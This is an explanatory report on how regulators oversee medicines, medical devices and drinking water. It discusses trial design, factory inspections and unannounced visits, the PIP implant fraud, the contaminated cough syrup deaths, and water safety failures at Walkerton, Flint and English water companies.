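In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and gradually raise the dose to see how much they can tolerate. In phase 2, they test it in up to several hundred patients to look for a useful dose and early evidence of benefit. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers randomly assign patients to one treatment or the other, so that only the treatment and chance can explain a difference between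 the groups. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, because a hopeful doctor might record milder symptoms. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved.

The company also has to say beforehand which outcome will decide whether the trial succeeded. If it measured 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one good result it could advertise.

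The regulator then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. It may accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a headache pill.

### What regulators check for themselves

The company usually designs the trials, pays for them and analyses the results. FDA statisticians therefore ask for the data on each patient and can rerun the analysis. This can show, for example, that the company excluded patients who dropped out because they felt worse. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on companies' analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot in which it examines patient data itself.

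Trial data can look sound even if a doctor invented a patient, so an inspector has to visit the clinic and compare the submitted data with the medical records. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists inspections of trial investigators, ethics committees, laboratories and the companies that apply for approval. Inspectors can't visit every clinic in a large trial, so they tend to choose those that enrolled many patients or produced odd results.

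Regulators also need to know that the factory can make the drug tested in the trial. Of the 156 inspections the FDA carried out in fiscal year 2025 to support decisions on applications, 53 were in the United States, 36 in China and 35 in India.

Factories matter even more for generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Their makers don't have to repeat the large trials and usually just test a small group of volunteers to show that the copy delivers the same ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, pointed out that two companies can make the same drug very differently, one with good equipment and trained staff and the other with neither. Patients, pharmacists and insurers can't tell the difference, so they mostly choose by price.

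### Watching for side effects

Trials can miss rare side effects, so doctors, patients and companies report suspected ones after a medicine is approved. The World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling these reports from several countries in 1968, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Its database, VigiBase, now holds more than 40 million reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent foundation in Sweden, runs the database and searches it for drugs and reactions that are reported together unusually often.

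The centre first works out how many reports of a pair to expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other:

Expected reports = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) / all reports

Suppose 2,000 reports name a certain drug and 40,000 of the 40 million name liver failure. The expected number naming both is 2. If there are actually 20, the centre calculates a score called the information component:

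log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(20.5 / 2.5) ≈ 3

A score of 3 means the pair appears about eight times as often as expected. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts keeps a single report from raising an alarm. If 0.01 reports are expected and one arrives, the raw ratio is 100, but the adjusted ratio is about 3.

A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction, because the disease may have caused it. Like pilots' confidential reports, these reports can't show how common a problem is. Researchers need medical records or a new trial to find that out.

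### Inside a factory inspection

The FDA chooses which factories to inspect mainly by risk. Under FDA guidance on types of inspection, staff should consider a factory's record, past recalls, the time since the last visit and the dangers of the product. For instance, a sterile injection ranks above a skin cream because a contaminated injection can kill.

Inspectors watch the work and may take samples, but they spend much of their time on records. Testing 20 tablets from a batch of a million reveals little about the rest, while the records can show whether the factory controlled every step. An inspector might choose one batch and follow it from the delivery of the ingredients to the final laboratory test, then search the laboratory's computer for deleted results.

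In *FDA Form 483s From India*, Brennan (2015) reviewed 50 lists of inspection findings from Indian factories. Most concerned fairly ordinary problems with procedures and documents. But some staff had altered official documents in front of an inspector or recorded important manufacturing data in pencil on scrap paper.

A factory can also hide a bad result by testing again. Thakur (2026) told a Senate committee about a 2009 FDA warning to Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, for discarding a failed result and replacing it with another. He thinks similar fraud continues because the FDA's penalties have not deterred it. Thakur once worked for Ranbaxy and exposed its fraud, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral observer.

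At the end of a visit, the inspectors hand the managers any significant findings on a document called Form 483. The company normally has 15 working days to answer if it wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding whether to issue a warning letter. The agency then gives the inspection one of three grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No action indicated | The inspectors found nothing that calls for action |
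| Voluntary action indicated | The company should correct problems that don't justify action by the FDA |
| Official action indicated | The problems are serious enough for the FDA to act |

The FDA typically finds over 90–95% of factories compliant, according to Pitts (2023) in *Understanding CGMP Inspections and 483s*. If a factory gets the worst grade, the agency can send a warning letter, refuse to approve new drugs made there or stop the factory's shipments at the border. In a serious case, it can go to court.

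These penalties can hurt patients too. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded and torn records at an Intas factory in India. The company stopped production there, and American hospitals ran short of cisplatin, a cancer drug. To avoid such shortages, the FDA has exempted some drugs from import bans. That may be right when patients would otherwise go untreated, but a manufacturer that knows its product is indispensable has less reason to fear an inspector.

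### Does it help to arrive unannounced?

For years, American factories mostly faced surprise inspections while foreign ones had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Inspectors needed visas and travel bookings, and often had the companies arrange them. McGraw Center's *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* describes hotel upgrades, golf outings, massages and trips to the Taj Mahal, which some FDA staff called "regulatory tourism". In 2014, the head of the FDA's India office started a trial of short-notice and unannounced visits, but the agency ended it in 2015.

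The FDA began another pilot in India in March 2022 and one in China in July 2023. By May 2024, it had made 94 unannounced visits in India and 16 in China, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). GAO recommended building better evaluation practices into the design of the pilot for unannounced visits. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reported that in January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results.

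On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad and clarify its rules against accepting company-provided travel. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that in India, the unannounced share of inspections by the agency's foreign offices rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026. In China, it rose from 19% to 61% over the same period.

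The best evidence that surprise matters comes from a working paper by Ball and his colleagues. They compared announced inspections of Indian factories before the pilot with unannounced inspections of the same factories during it. The odds of the worst grade were nearly three and a half times as high when inspections were unannounced. For a factory with a 10% chance of the worst grade in an announced inspection, that would mean a chance of about 28% in an unannounced one.

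Comparing each factory with itself rules out many other explanations, such as better factories getting more notice. But the surprise visits came after the announced ones. Some factories may have deteriorated during the pandemic, when, according to GAO, the FDA largely paused inspections, and inspectors may have been stricter because they were part of a pilot. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Ball testified. Still, the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with airport screeners doing worse when they didn't recognise the testers.

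Ball is less convincing on whether surprise inspections make drugs safer. His team found more serious side effects from drugs made in Indian factories with announced inspections than from those made in similar American factories with unannounced ones, but the two groups differ in country as well as notice. In a separate study, the team compared generic drugs with the same ingredient, form and route into the body, and found over 50% more reports of serious side effects for Indian drugs than for American ones. That study suggests a manufacturing problem, but it can't show how much of it surprise inspections would solve.

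When the FDA announced the change, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA’s Foreign Mfg Inspections* reports that GAO had earlier found similar levels of deficiencies in foreign and domestic drug factories. The two claims may describe different inspections, since the FDA's announcement covered food as well as medical products and gave no years.

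Surprise inspections also depend on inspectors being able to reach the site. Bioprocess Online (2025) describes language barriers, heavy travel, high staff turnover and a backlog in China caused partly by withheld visas. Having to arrange a visa and an interpreter for a particular town also makes it hard to keep a visit secret. *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that foreign inspections had not returned to their pre-pandemic level.

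### Europe's private device checkers

In the US, the FDA itself reviews most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. In the EU, the manufacturer of a simple device such as a walking frame can declare that the device meets the law. For a riskier device, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national government has approved and "notified" to the European Commission. With one certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU.

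The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it, so a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one.

### The PIP fraud

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, in 1991. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality system and the file that described its implants. The file named a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. PIP instead filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

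TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's staff hid the containers of industrial silicone and the papers that mentioned them. The auditors checked procedures and documents but never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Comparing the amount of NuSil gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud.

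The FDA had inspected PIP in 2000 because the company wanted to sell saltwater-filled implants in the United States. It sent Mas a warning letter about poor manufacturing, although not about the gel. European authorities let PIP carry on selling for another decade.

Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing too often. After more reports and a tip-off, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then, about 400,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. British experts later concluded that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel caused cancer. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

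Courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland should compensate the women. The company argued that PIP had deceived it too and that its job was to audit the quality system, not to search for crime. In 2017, in a case brought by a German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

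The European court's ruling may have been a fair reading of the old law, but the duty it described does little against fraud. Auditors had to look harder only after finding evidence of a problem, which a competent fraudster would hide from them.

Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, notified bodies must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, test samples, and compare the raw materials it buys with the products it makes. They must also rotate their auditors. National and EU experts jointly assess the notified bodies, and panels of independent doctors and scientists review some of the riskiest devices.

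Manufacturers still choose and pay their auditors. They also struggled to get certificates because there were too few notified bodies, so the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. Europe has made a fraud like PIP's harder to hide, but nobody has yet measured whether patients are safer.

### Common rules for drug companies

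Before 1990, a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat tests because each regulator wanted them done differently. Regulators and industry associations from all three then set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes technical guidelines on topics such as running trials and laying out applications. It has more than 20 members, including the regulators of China and Brazil.

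ICH members agree on what evidence to ask for, so a company can run one set of tests and send the results to several regulators. Each regulator still decides for itself whether the drug is worth its risks, and they may disagree. GMP-Verlag's *FDA Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* reports that in November 2026 the ICH assembly adopted a new guideline on stability testing, which shows how long a drug lasts in storage, including in heat and humidity.

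Common rules clearly reduce repeated work and animal testing. Their effect on safety is harder to establish, because drugs have changed in many other ways since 1990. Drug companies' associations belong to ICH alongside regulators, which brings in expertise but also lets the industry help write the rules it must follow.

### Recognising another country's inspections

Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the EU and the United States use each other's inspections of drug factories. Each side first assessed the other's inspectorates, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised those of every EU country. The FDA can still send its own inspectors if it has doubts. The United States has a similar agreement with Britain, and neither agreement covers medical devices.

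The FDA recognised 393 foreign inspections under these agreements in fiscal year 2025. Its annual report divides them by region, alongside its own inspections and the number of registered factories and other sites:

| Region | Registered drug and device sites | Sites inspected by the FDA | Foreign inspections recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,553 | 218 | 0 |
| European Union | 4,830 | 227 | 368 |
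| India | 1,417 | 217 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 793 | 51 | 25 |
| Other foreign countries | 7,073 | 279 | 0 |

The table understates the share of sites the FDA visits, because many registered sites make simple devices that these inspection counts leave out. Recognition works best between countries with strong regulators, where extra inspectors are least needed, so its main safety benefit is that the FDA can send its inspectors elsewhere. The FDA has also started to use its partners' inspections in third countries, so a European inspection of an Indian factory could replace one by the FDA.

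The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is looser, because its members don't have to accept one another's inspections. More than 50 authorities belong to it. They share a guide to good manufacturing, train inspectors together and assess applicants before admitting them, which gives members a reason to trust one another's reports. India's regulator did not belong when contaminated Indian syrups killed children in 2022 and 2025.

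Inspectorates can also divide up the work without a binding agreement. If each knows where the others are going, they can avoid inspecting one factory repeatedly while missing another. In a programme for factories that make active ingredients, 13 authorities shared information on 936 sites and 1,684 inspections between 2017 and 2024, according to GMP-Verlag. These figures don't show how many bad medicines the programme stopped.

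### One audit for five countries

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). In a single audit, a private auditor checks a manufacturer's quality system against the rules of each member country where the manufacturer sells. The five regulators use the same report. Canada has required the audit for most devices above the lowest risk class since 2019. The US FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection but still investigates suspected problems itself.

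Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5. A fault with only an indirect effect on the device starts at 1, and one with a direct effect starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if the last audits found the same fault, another if the manufacturer had no written procedure and another if defective devices left the factory, up to 5. The auditor must alert the regulators within five working days after finding a single grade 5, more than two grade 4s or any sign of fraud.

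Manufacturers choose and pay these auditors, as they do in Europe. One of the audit firms is a subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland. The five regulators assess the firms and watch some of their audits. This should make it harder for firms to compete for clients by being lenient, because a firm that loses recognition loses access to all five markets. After a three-year pilot, the regulators judged the programme workable and started it in full in 2017, but they did not test whether it led to fewer injuries.

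### The contaminated syrups

Medicinal syrups need a liquid such as propylene glycol or glycerine to dissolve the drug. Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol look much the same and cost less, but they destroy the kidneys. Regulators have known about the danger since 1937, when a syrup made with diethylene glycol killed more than 100 Americans. In response, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

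Contaminated medicines are still killing children. WHO's *Contaminated medicines affecting children* (2023) reports more than 300 deaths, mostly of children, from contaminated medicines found in The Gambia, Indonesia, Uzbekistan and elsewhere from 2022. The syrups in The Gambia and Uzbekistan came from two Indian companies, Maiden Pharmaceuticals and Marion Biotech, while Indonesian companies made the syrups that killed children in Indonesia.

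The first missing check was the drug maker's own. It should test every container of a risky ingredient before using it, because the label may be false. In Indonesia, a chemical trader had put a genuine supplier's labels on drums of toxic ethylene glycol. Investigators in Pakistan later found suspect drums of propylene glycol that contained between 0.76% and 100% ethylene glycol, according to Springer Medicine. Because the drums varied so much, testing one in ten could easily miss the poison. Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines* repeated WHO's call for manufacturers to run these tests before using the ingredients.

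The makers, the exporting government or the importing government could also have caught the contamination by testing the finished syrup. The Gambia had no laboratory that could do this, so WHO had samples tested abroad. Indian government laboratories later said that samples Maiden had kept at its factory were clean. This doesn't clear the company, because Maiden controlled those samples and they may not have matched the syrup it exported.

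India has required laboratory tests of cough syrups before export since June 2023, but it did not require the same tests for syrups sold in India. In autumn 2025, a syrup called Coldrif, made by the Indian company Sresan, killed children in the state of Madhya Pradesh. One sample contained 48.6% diethylene glycol, when the permitted limit is 0.1%, according to Scroll's *WHO warns against three contaminated Indian cough syrups*. Inspectors who visited the factory after the deaths found more than 300 violations.

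Reports at the time gave between 20 and 22 deaths, but Deccan Chronicle's *Toxic Diethylene Glycol (DEG) in Contaminated Cough Syrup May Be Key Reason* later put the number at 25 in one district. According to the newspaper's account of the charge sheet against 11 people, nobody had checked the syrup at any point between the purchase of the raw materials and the shop. An outside expert had told a local doctor about an earlier case in which children died from diethylene glycol, and investigators found serious lapses in preventing more deaths after the first ones.

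In June 2026, India restricted sales of cough syrup in the hope of making distribution more responsible, according to Crítica's *La India restringe la venta de jarabes para la tos* (2026). Tighter sales rules may make a bad batch easier to trace and keep some children from taking syrups they don't need, but they can't detect a mislabelled drum of ingredients. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three manufacturers and found a pattern of legal loopholes and delayed accountability. Other companies may have concluded from this pattern that skipping the tests carries little risk.

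### How the warnings crossed borders

WHO sends alerts about dangerous medicines to the health authorities of all 194 member states, naming the product, maker and batch. It issued seven alerts about contaminated liquid medicines between October 2022 and the Coldrif deaths, according to The South First's *WHO warns of regulatory gap as toxic cough syrups kill 21 children*.

These alerts help most when a product has already spread. A Philippine FDA notice relayed an alert about syrups labelled as coming from Pharmix, a Pakistani company. One batch, made in February 2022, turned up in Belize, Fiji, Laos, the Maldives and Pakistan in November 2023. It had been in circulation for up to 21 months, but with the alert, every other country could tell which bottles to look for.

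In the Coldrif case, WHO learned of clusters of illness and deaths on 30 September 2025, and India reported the contamination to it on 8 October (Eglovitch, 2025, *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India*). WHO published its *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* on 13 October, and Peru's regulator, Digemid, passed it on ten days later in *ALERTA 118 25* (2025). India told WHO that none of the syrup had been exported, so the delay may have done little harm abroad. A more widely sold syrup could have killed children in many countries during those weeks.

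Alerts also can't catch a trader who relabels a drum and sells the next one under another name. In October 2026, WHO signed an agreement with INTERPOL, the international police organisation, to cooperate on threats to both health and security (WHO, 2026). The police could help trace drums to the people who filled them, which medicines regulators often lack the power to do.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

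The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after it gave notice. Americans can still read WHO's alerts, which are public, and the FDA has its own sources. The FDA posted a notice about the Indian syrups on 10 October 2025, three days before WHO issued its alert, according to OSAC's *Health Alert*. ICH, PIC/S, MDSAP and the agreements with the EU and Britain don't depend on WHO membership.

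The United States loses its seat in the meetings where WHO's members plan their response to contaminated and fake medicines. It probably also loses some of the informal exchange before an alert. The Uppsala database doesn't depend on American dues, but the United States has sent it more reports than any other country. If those reports stopped, all countries would take longer to detect rare side effects.

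The US withdrawal from WHO will probably harm countries with weak regulators more than it harms the United States. The country was WHO's largest government donor, and its departure left less money for testing samples, training inspectors and investigating suspicious deaths. The FDA can send an inspector to India when it distrusts a factory, but The Gambia needed WHO's help even to find out what was in a suspect medicine.

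## How is drinking water kept safe, and who checks?

A town uses water all day and can store only a small reserve, so a water company can't hold tap water back until a laboratory has tested it, the way a medicines regulator can hold a suspect syrup. The company therefore has to catch most problems before the water leaves the treatment works. In many countries it also does most of its own testing, so public safety depends on whether it reports bad results and whether anyone checks.

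### Why tests at the tap come too late

Laboratories usually check for faecal contamination by testing for E. coli, a gut bacterium. The test typically takes 18 to 24 hours because the bacteria have to multiply before laboratories can detect them, and people go on drinking the water in the meantime. Doctors find out even later, because infected people take days to fall ill and many never seek treatment. WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* therefore warn against relying only on tests of the finished water, even frequent ones.

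Testing works better for most chemicals. Arsenic, for example, usually does its harm over years, so a company that finds too much of it in a routine sample still has time to act.

WHO's alternative combines health-based targets, a water safety plan for each supply and independent surveillance. A health-based target starts with how much illness a country will tolerate. WHO uses one benchmark of one-millionth of a year of healthy life, or about 30 seconds, lost per person per year. Scientists work out how many germs people could swallow without exceeding the target, and engineers then calculate how much treatment the water needs.

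Suppose a river contains 10 parasites per litre and the target allows one in 100,000 litres. Treatment has to reduce the number a millionfold. Filters that remove 99.9% of the parasites, followed by ultraviolet lamps that disable 99.9% of the rest, would be enough, since 10 × 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.00001 per litre. But to confirm this at the tap, a laboratory would, by the rule of three, have to search about 300,000 litres without finding a parasite. Engineers instead test the filters and lamps separately and multiply the results, as aircraft makers do with redundant parts.

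But the two barriers may not fail independently. Cloudy water can protect germs from disinfection, so a broken filter may also make the lamps less effective. Even if the lamps kept working perfectly, one day without filtration would raise that day's exposure a thousandfold and nearly quadruple the average for the year. Operators therefore need to know within minutes that a filter has failed.

### What goes into a water safety plan

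A water safety plan covers the whole supply, from the source to the customer's tap. Suppose a town takes its water from a well near a cattle farm. The supplier's team visits the whole system, maps it and lists what could go wrong, including heavy rain washing manure into the well. The team rates each event by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that it can deal with the worst risks first.

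The team then looks for ways to control each risk, such as fencing off the cattle and adding chlorine. It has to validate these controls by getting evidence that they can work. For chlorine, engineers might show that the dose kills the bacteria even when the pump is running at full speed. Operators also have to monitor the controls every day. A sensor can show almost immediately how much chlorine is left in the water, and the plan should state the lowest safe reading and what to do if the level falls below it, such as shutting off the pump.

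Laboratory tests at the tap are still useful because they can show that the plan as a whole isn't working. The team should also revise the plan after an accident or near miss.

A body separate from the supplier, usually the health ministry, carries out surveillance. WHO recommends this separation because a supplier that judges its own water has a conflict of interest. This body can audit the supplier, run its own water tests, or do both. It also needs the legal power to make the supplier tell customers to boil their water.

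### How auditors check the plan

*A practical guide to auditing water safety plans* (2015), by WHO and the International Water Association, recommends audits that begin as friendly advice and become stricter. A large supplier should have an informal audit six to nine months after it starts work on its plan. Formal audits generally follow after the first year, because an earlier one would only produce a long and discouraging list of unfinished work. Once the plan is well established, a large supplier should have an audit every year or two, and a small supplier every two to five years.

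The auditor reads the plan and then visits the site to see whether the plan is accurate. For the well near the cattle farm, she would check that the plan mentions manure and that the team hasn't copied its list of hazards from another town. She would compare the chlorine sensor's reading with the written log, look in the storeroom for the right chemicals and ask the operator what he does when the reading falls too low. Águas do Algarve, a Portuguese supplier, estimates that its audits are 50% desk work, 40% field visits and 10% interviews.

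Auditors may score each item, for example from 0 for work that hasn't started to 5 for work that is complete and regularly reviewed. WHO warns them not to take the scores too seriously and tells them to explain how the supplier should improve. Before leaving, auditors discuss their findings with the supplier, which can also comment on the draft report but can't make them change it.

Countries choose their auditors differently. In the Australian state of Victoria, water suppliers pay private consultants to audit them. The consultants must have seven years' relevant experience, pass an exam, a practical test and a psychometric test, and renew their certificates every four years. In England and Wales, the Drinking Water Inspectorate uses its own staff, and the industry pays for it. Victoria's requirements should keep out incompetent auditors, but auditors there still have a motive to please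 the clients who pay them.

WHO expects suppliers to know about most audits in advance and sees only an occasional role for surprise visits. Advance notice makes sense when the auditor has come to teach, and it ensures that the right staff are there. But the surprise inspections of Indian drug factories suggest that advance notice also hides problems, and a careless water operator can easily add the right amount of chlorine for one day.

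In a survey by WHO and the International Water Association, about 40 countries reported policies or rules that promoted or required water safety plans. Only half of the countries with such policies said they required external audits, and fewer than half of those had decided how often to hold them.

### Do the plans make water safer?

*Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Kumpel, Delaire and colleagues, 2018) compared 99 water supplies in 12 countries before and after they adopted water safety plans. At 82 of them, managers said the plan had led to better infrastructure, such as new reservoirs or automatic chlorination. The typical supply went from testing for germs 3 times a year to 12 times, and the median score for operations and management rose from 9% to 44%.

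The share of water tests that met national standards did not change significantly. This doesn't show that the plans failed, because the typical supply with earlier results already reported 100% compliance. Many supplies had no earlier results, and those with the most room for improvement kept the worst records. Data on illness were too poor to use, partly because the hospitals and the water supplies served different areas.

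The improvements in management may not all be due to the plans either. The study had no comparison group, governments and WHO staff chose the supplies non-randomly, and at about two-thirds of the supplies the "before" figures were collected after work on the plan had begun. Three of the eight researchers worked for WHO, which promotes the plans, though the researchers were open about these weaknesses.

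Water supplies with higher audit scores generally did no better on the outcomes the researchers measured. The data may have been too patchy to show a connection, but some audits may also have given high scores for good paperwork. Auditors in Laos had already found that their first form focused on writing the plan, so they changed it to give more weight to carrying it out.

Iceland has better evidence because it made suppliers control risks in this way early on and has more than a decade of records on water quality and illness. After suppliers adopted plans, their water failed quality standards less often, and people in the areas they served were about 14% less likely to see a doctor about diarrhoea. But these results come from only seven utilities in a rich country. At five utilities in France and Spain, illness fell in only one place.

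A smaller project in rural Nepal did have a comparison group. *Assessing the Impact of a Risk-Based Intervention on Piped Water Quality* covers five communities that received help with water safety and three that didn't. Over eight months, water quality improved at taps and in homes in the five communities. With only eight communities, a local problem in one or two could change the result a lot.

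Together, the studies make it likely that a water safety plan helps when the supplier carries it out, but many suppliers don't. *Status of Water Safety Plan Development and Implementation in Uganda* (Kanyesigye, Marks and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the 20 plans written in Uganda over 15 years were incomplete, although the country was one of the first in Africa to use them.

A supplier can also have a plan and ignore the warnings. In 2016, about 5,500 of the 14,000 people in Havelock North, New Zealand, fell ill after sheep faeces got into their untreated well water. *When the implementation of water safety plans fail* reports that people had dismissed earlier findings of E. coli as probable mistakes in sampling or testing. They had focused on complying narrowly with the law, and the plan had done little to help them understand the risks.

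### Walkerton: the result that went to the wrong person

In May 2000, heavy rain washed cattle manure into a shallow well in Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 4,800 people. Around 2,300 people fell ill and seven died.

The town's water operators were supposed to measure the chlorine in the water every day, but often wrote down figures without measuring. On 17 May, a private laboratory told the manager, Stan Koebel, that it had found E. coli, according to BTW Media. The laboratory did not tell the public health authorities. When the authorities noticed the illness two days later and asked about the water, Koebel assured them that it was fine. The authorities still issued a warning to boil water on 21 May, and received the results of their own E. coli tests on 23 May. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, the operators then altered their records to hide that the system had run without chlorine.

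Ontario's government had stopped testing water for towns in 1996, which pushed most of them to private laboratories. The environment ministry knew that laboratories should report dangerous results directly to the authorities, but it only recommended this, in a document it sent to towns on request. The Walkerton Inquiry found no evidence that Walkerton had asked for or received the document. In a passage quoted by CUPE, a public employees' union, the inquiry concluded that compulsory reporting would have brought the warning forward to 19 May at the latest and prevented hundreds of illnesses. Ontario made direct reporting compulsory that August.

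But the water had been contaminated for days by 19 May. The inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak, because they could have shut off the pump before the contaminated water reached the town. The ministry had inspected Walkerton's system in 1998 and found E. coli in past samples and too little chlorine, but it never returned to check whether the operators had fixed the problems. An inspector could have exposed the false records by comparing how much chlorine the operators bought with how much water they pumped, much as auditors could have caught the French implant maker PIP by checking its gel purchases.

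### Flint: the samples that hid the lead

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated lake water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River to save money. It did not add a chemical to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes dissolved into the water. Tests at the treatment plant could not detect the lead, because it got in after the water left the plant.

American rules made cities sample tap water in homes at high risk of lead contamination, such as those with lead pipes. A city had to act if more than 10% of samples contained over 15 parts per billion of lead. Flint told residents to run their taps for several minutes the night before they took a sample, which can wash out some of the lead. The city also could not show that it had chosen homes with lead pipes.

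Even so, eight of the 71 samples from the first half of 2015, or 11%, were above 15 parts per billion, which was enough to require action. State officials then had the city drop two of the eight. One, at 104 parts per billion, came from a house with a water filter, and officials said the other did not come from an eligible home. This left six of 69 samples above 15 parts per billion, or 9%, and Flint passed. Excluding either sample may be defensible under the rules, but officials had no comparable reason to trust the other 69, given how the city had collected them.

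Outsiders uncovered the problem. Residents worked with Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, to sample water from more than 250 homes, and a tenth of the homes had about 25 parts per billion of lead or more. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, found that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9% after the switch. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015.

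Flushing a tap before the water stands overnight for a sample can make the measured lead level misleadingly low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised cities in 2016 not to ask residents to do this, and it prohibited such instructions in rules it issued in 2021. A city could still get a misleadingly low result by sampling homes without lead pipes, so a regulator also needs to check the city's records of where those pipes are.

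### England: should companies monitor themselves?

English water companies test their own tap water and much of their own treated sewage. The Drinking Water Inspectorate receives the tap water results every month and uses them, along with complaints and incident reports, to decide which companies to audit. Most companies get at least one site audit a year. Nearly all tap samples meet the standards.

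Sewage has caused much more trouble. In 2019, the economic regulator, Ofwat, announced a £126 million package of penalties and customer rebates for Southern Water. The company's staff had sometimes stopped the flow from sewage works when samples were due, so that there was nothing to test. Because the company knew when the sampler was coming and could control the flow, the results were almost worthless.

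The government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead an Independent Water Commission, which reported in July 2025. Readers disagreed about what it recommended for self-monitoring. Slaughter and May, a law firm, described the recommendation as "significant reform", while The Rivers Trust, an environmental charity, welcomed a recommendation to end self-monitoring (*Independent Water Commission Report could lead to dramatic improvements*).

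Ministers said they would end it. According to Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report*, they promised real-time monitoring across the sewage system, with the results online. They also decided to abolish Ofwat and combine its work with that of the Drinking Water Inspectorate and parts of two environmental agencies in a single regulator. The merger needs an Act of Parliament, and the government set out its plans in a white paper in January 2026. Parliament had passed the Water (Special Measures) Act in February 2025, before the commission reported. It requires companies to publish discharges from emergency sewage overflows within an hour and makes it easier to prosecute executives who obstruct investigators.

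Real-time monitoring would make it much harder to do what Southern Water did, because staff can't prepare for a sampling day if the sensor runs all the time. Someone still has to check that the sensor is accurate and in the right place, and if only the company does that, it will still be monitoring itself. The merger also carries a risk. The inspectorate is a small specialist body that deals only with drinking water, which a large regulator under public pressure over polluted rivers could neglect.

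### Who checks the computers in American waterworks?

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. They must review both every five years. Each system certifies to the EPA that it has done this, but doesn't send in the assessment. Most American water systems are too small for the law to cover, but together they serve a small share of the population.

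A manager's signature on a certificate of this kind doesn't prove that the assessment is complete. In May 2024, the EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements of the law, for instance by leaving sections out of their assessments. Some still used default passwords or let all staff share one login. The inspected systems may not be typical, but the EPA's inspector general also found critical or high-risk problems in 97 of the 1,062 systems his office scanned from the outside.

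State inspectors visit water systems every few years for a "sanitary survey", which covers the source, treatment, pumps and operation. In March 2023, the EPA tried to add an independent check on cybersecurity by telling states to include it in these surveys. An attacker who changes a chemical dose can make people as ill as a broken pump can. The agency argued that its existing rules already covered cybersecurity, because the surveys must examine equipment and operation, and computers now control much of the equipment.

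Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new legal duty by memorandum, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. They also pointed out that Congress had chosen self-certification for cybersecurity in the 2018 law. Few sanitary inspectors, who know about wells and filters, could judge a computer network. Small systems would have to pay for repairs out of their customers' bills, and some feared that state open-records laws would expose their weaknesses to attackers.

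A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October without the court ever deciding who was right. The utilities had a strong case on procedure and a reasonable one on the inspectors' skills. Their objection about cost was weaker, since changing a default password costs almost nothing, though replacing old controllers is expensive.

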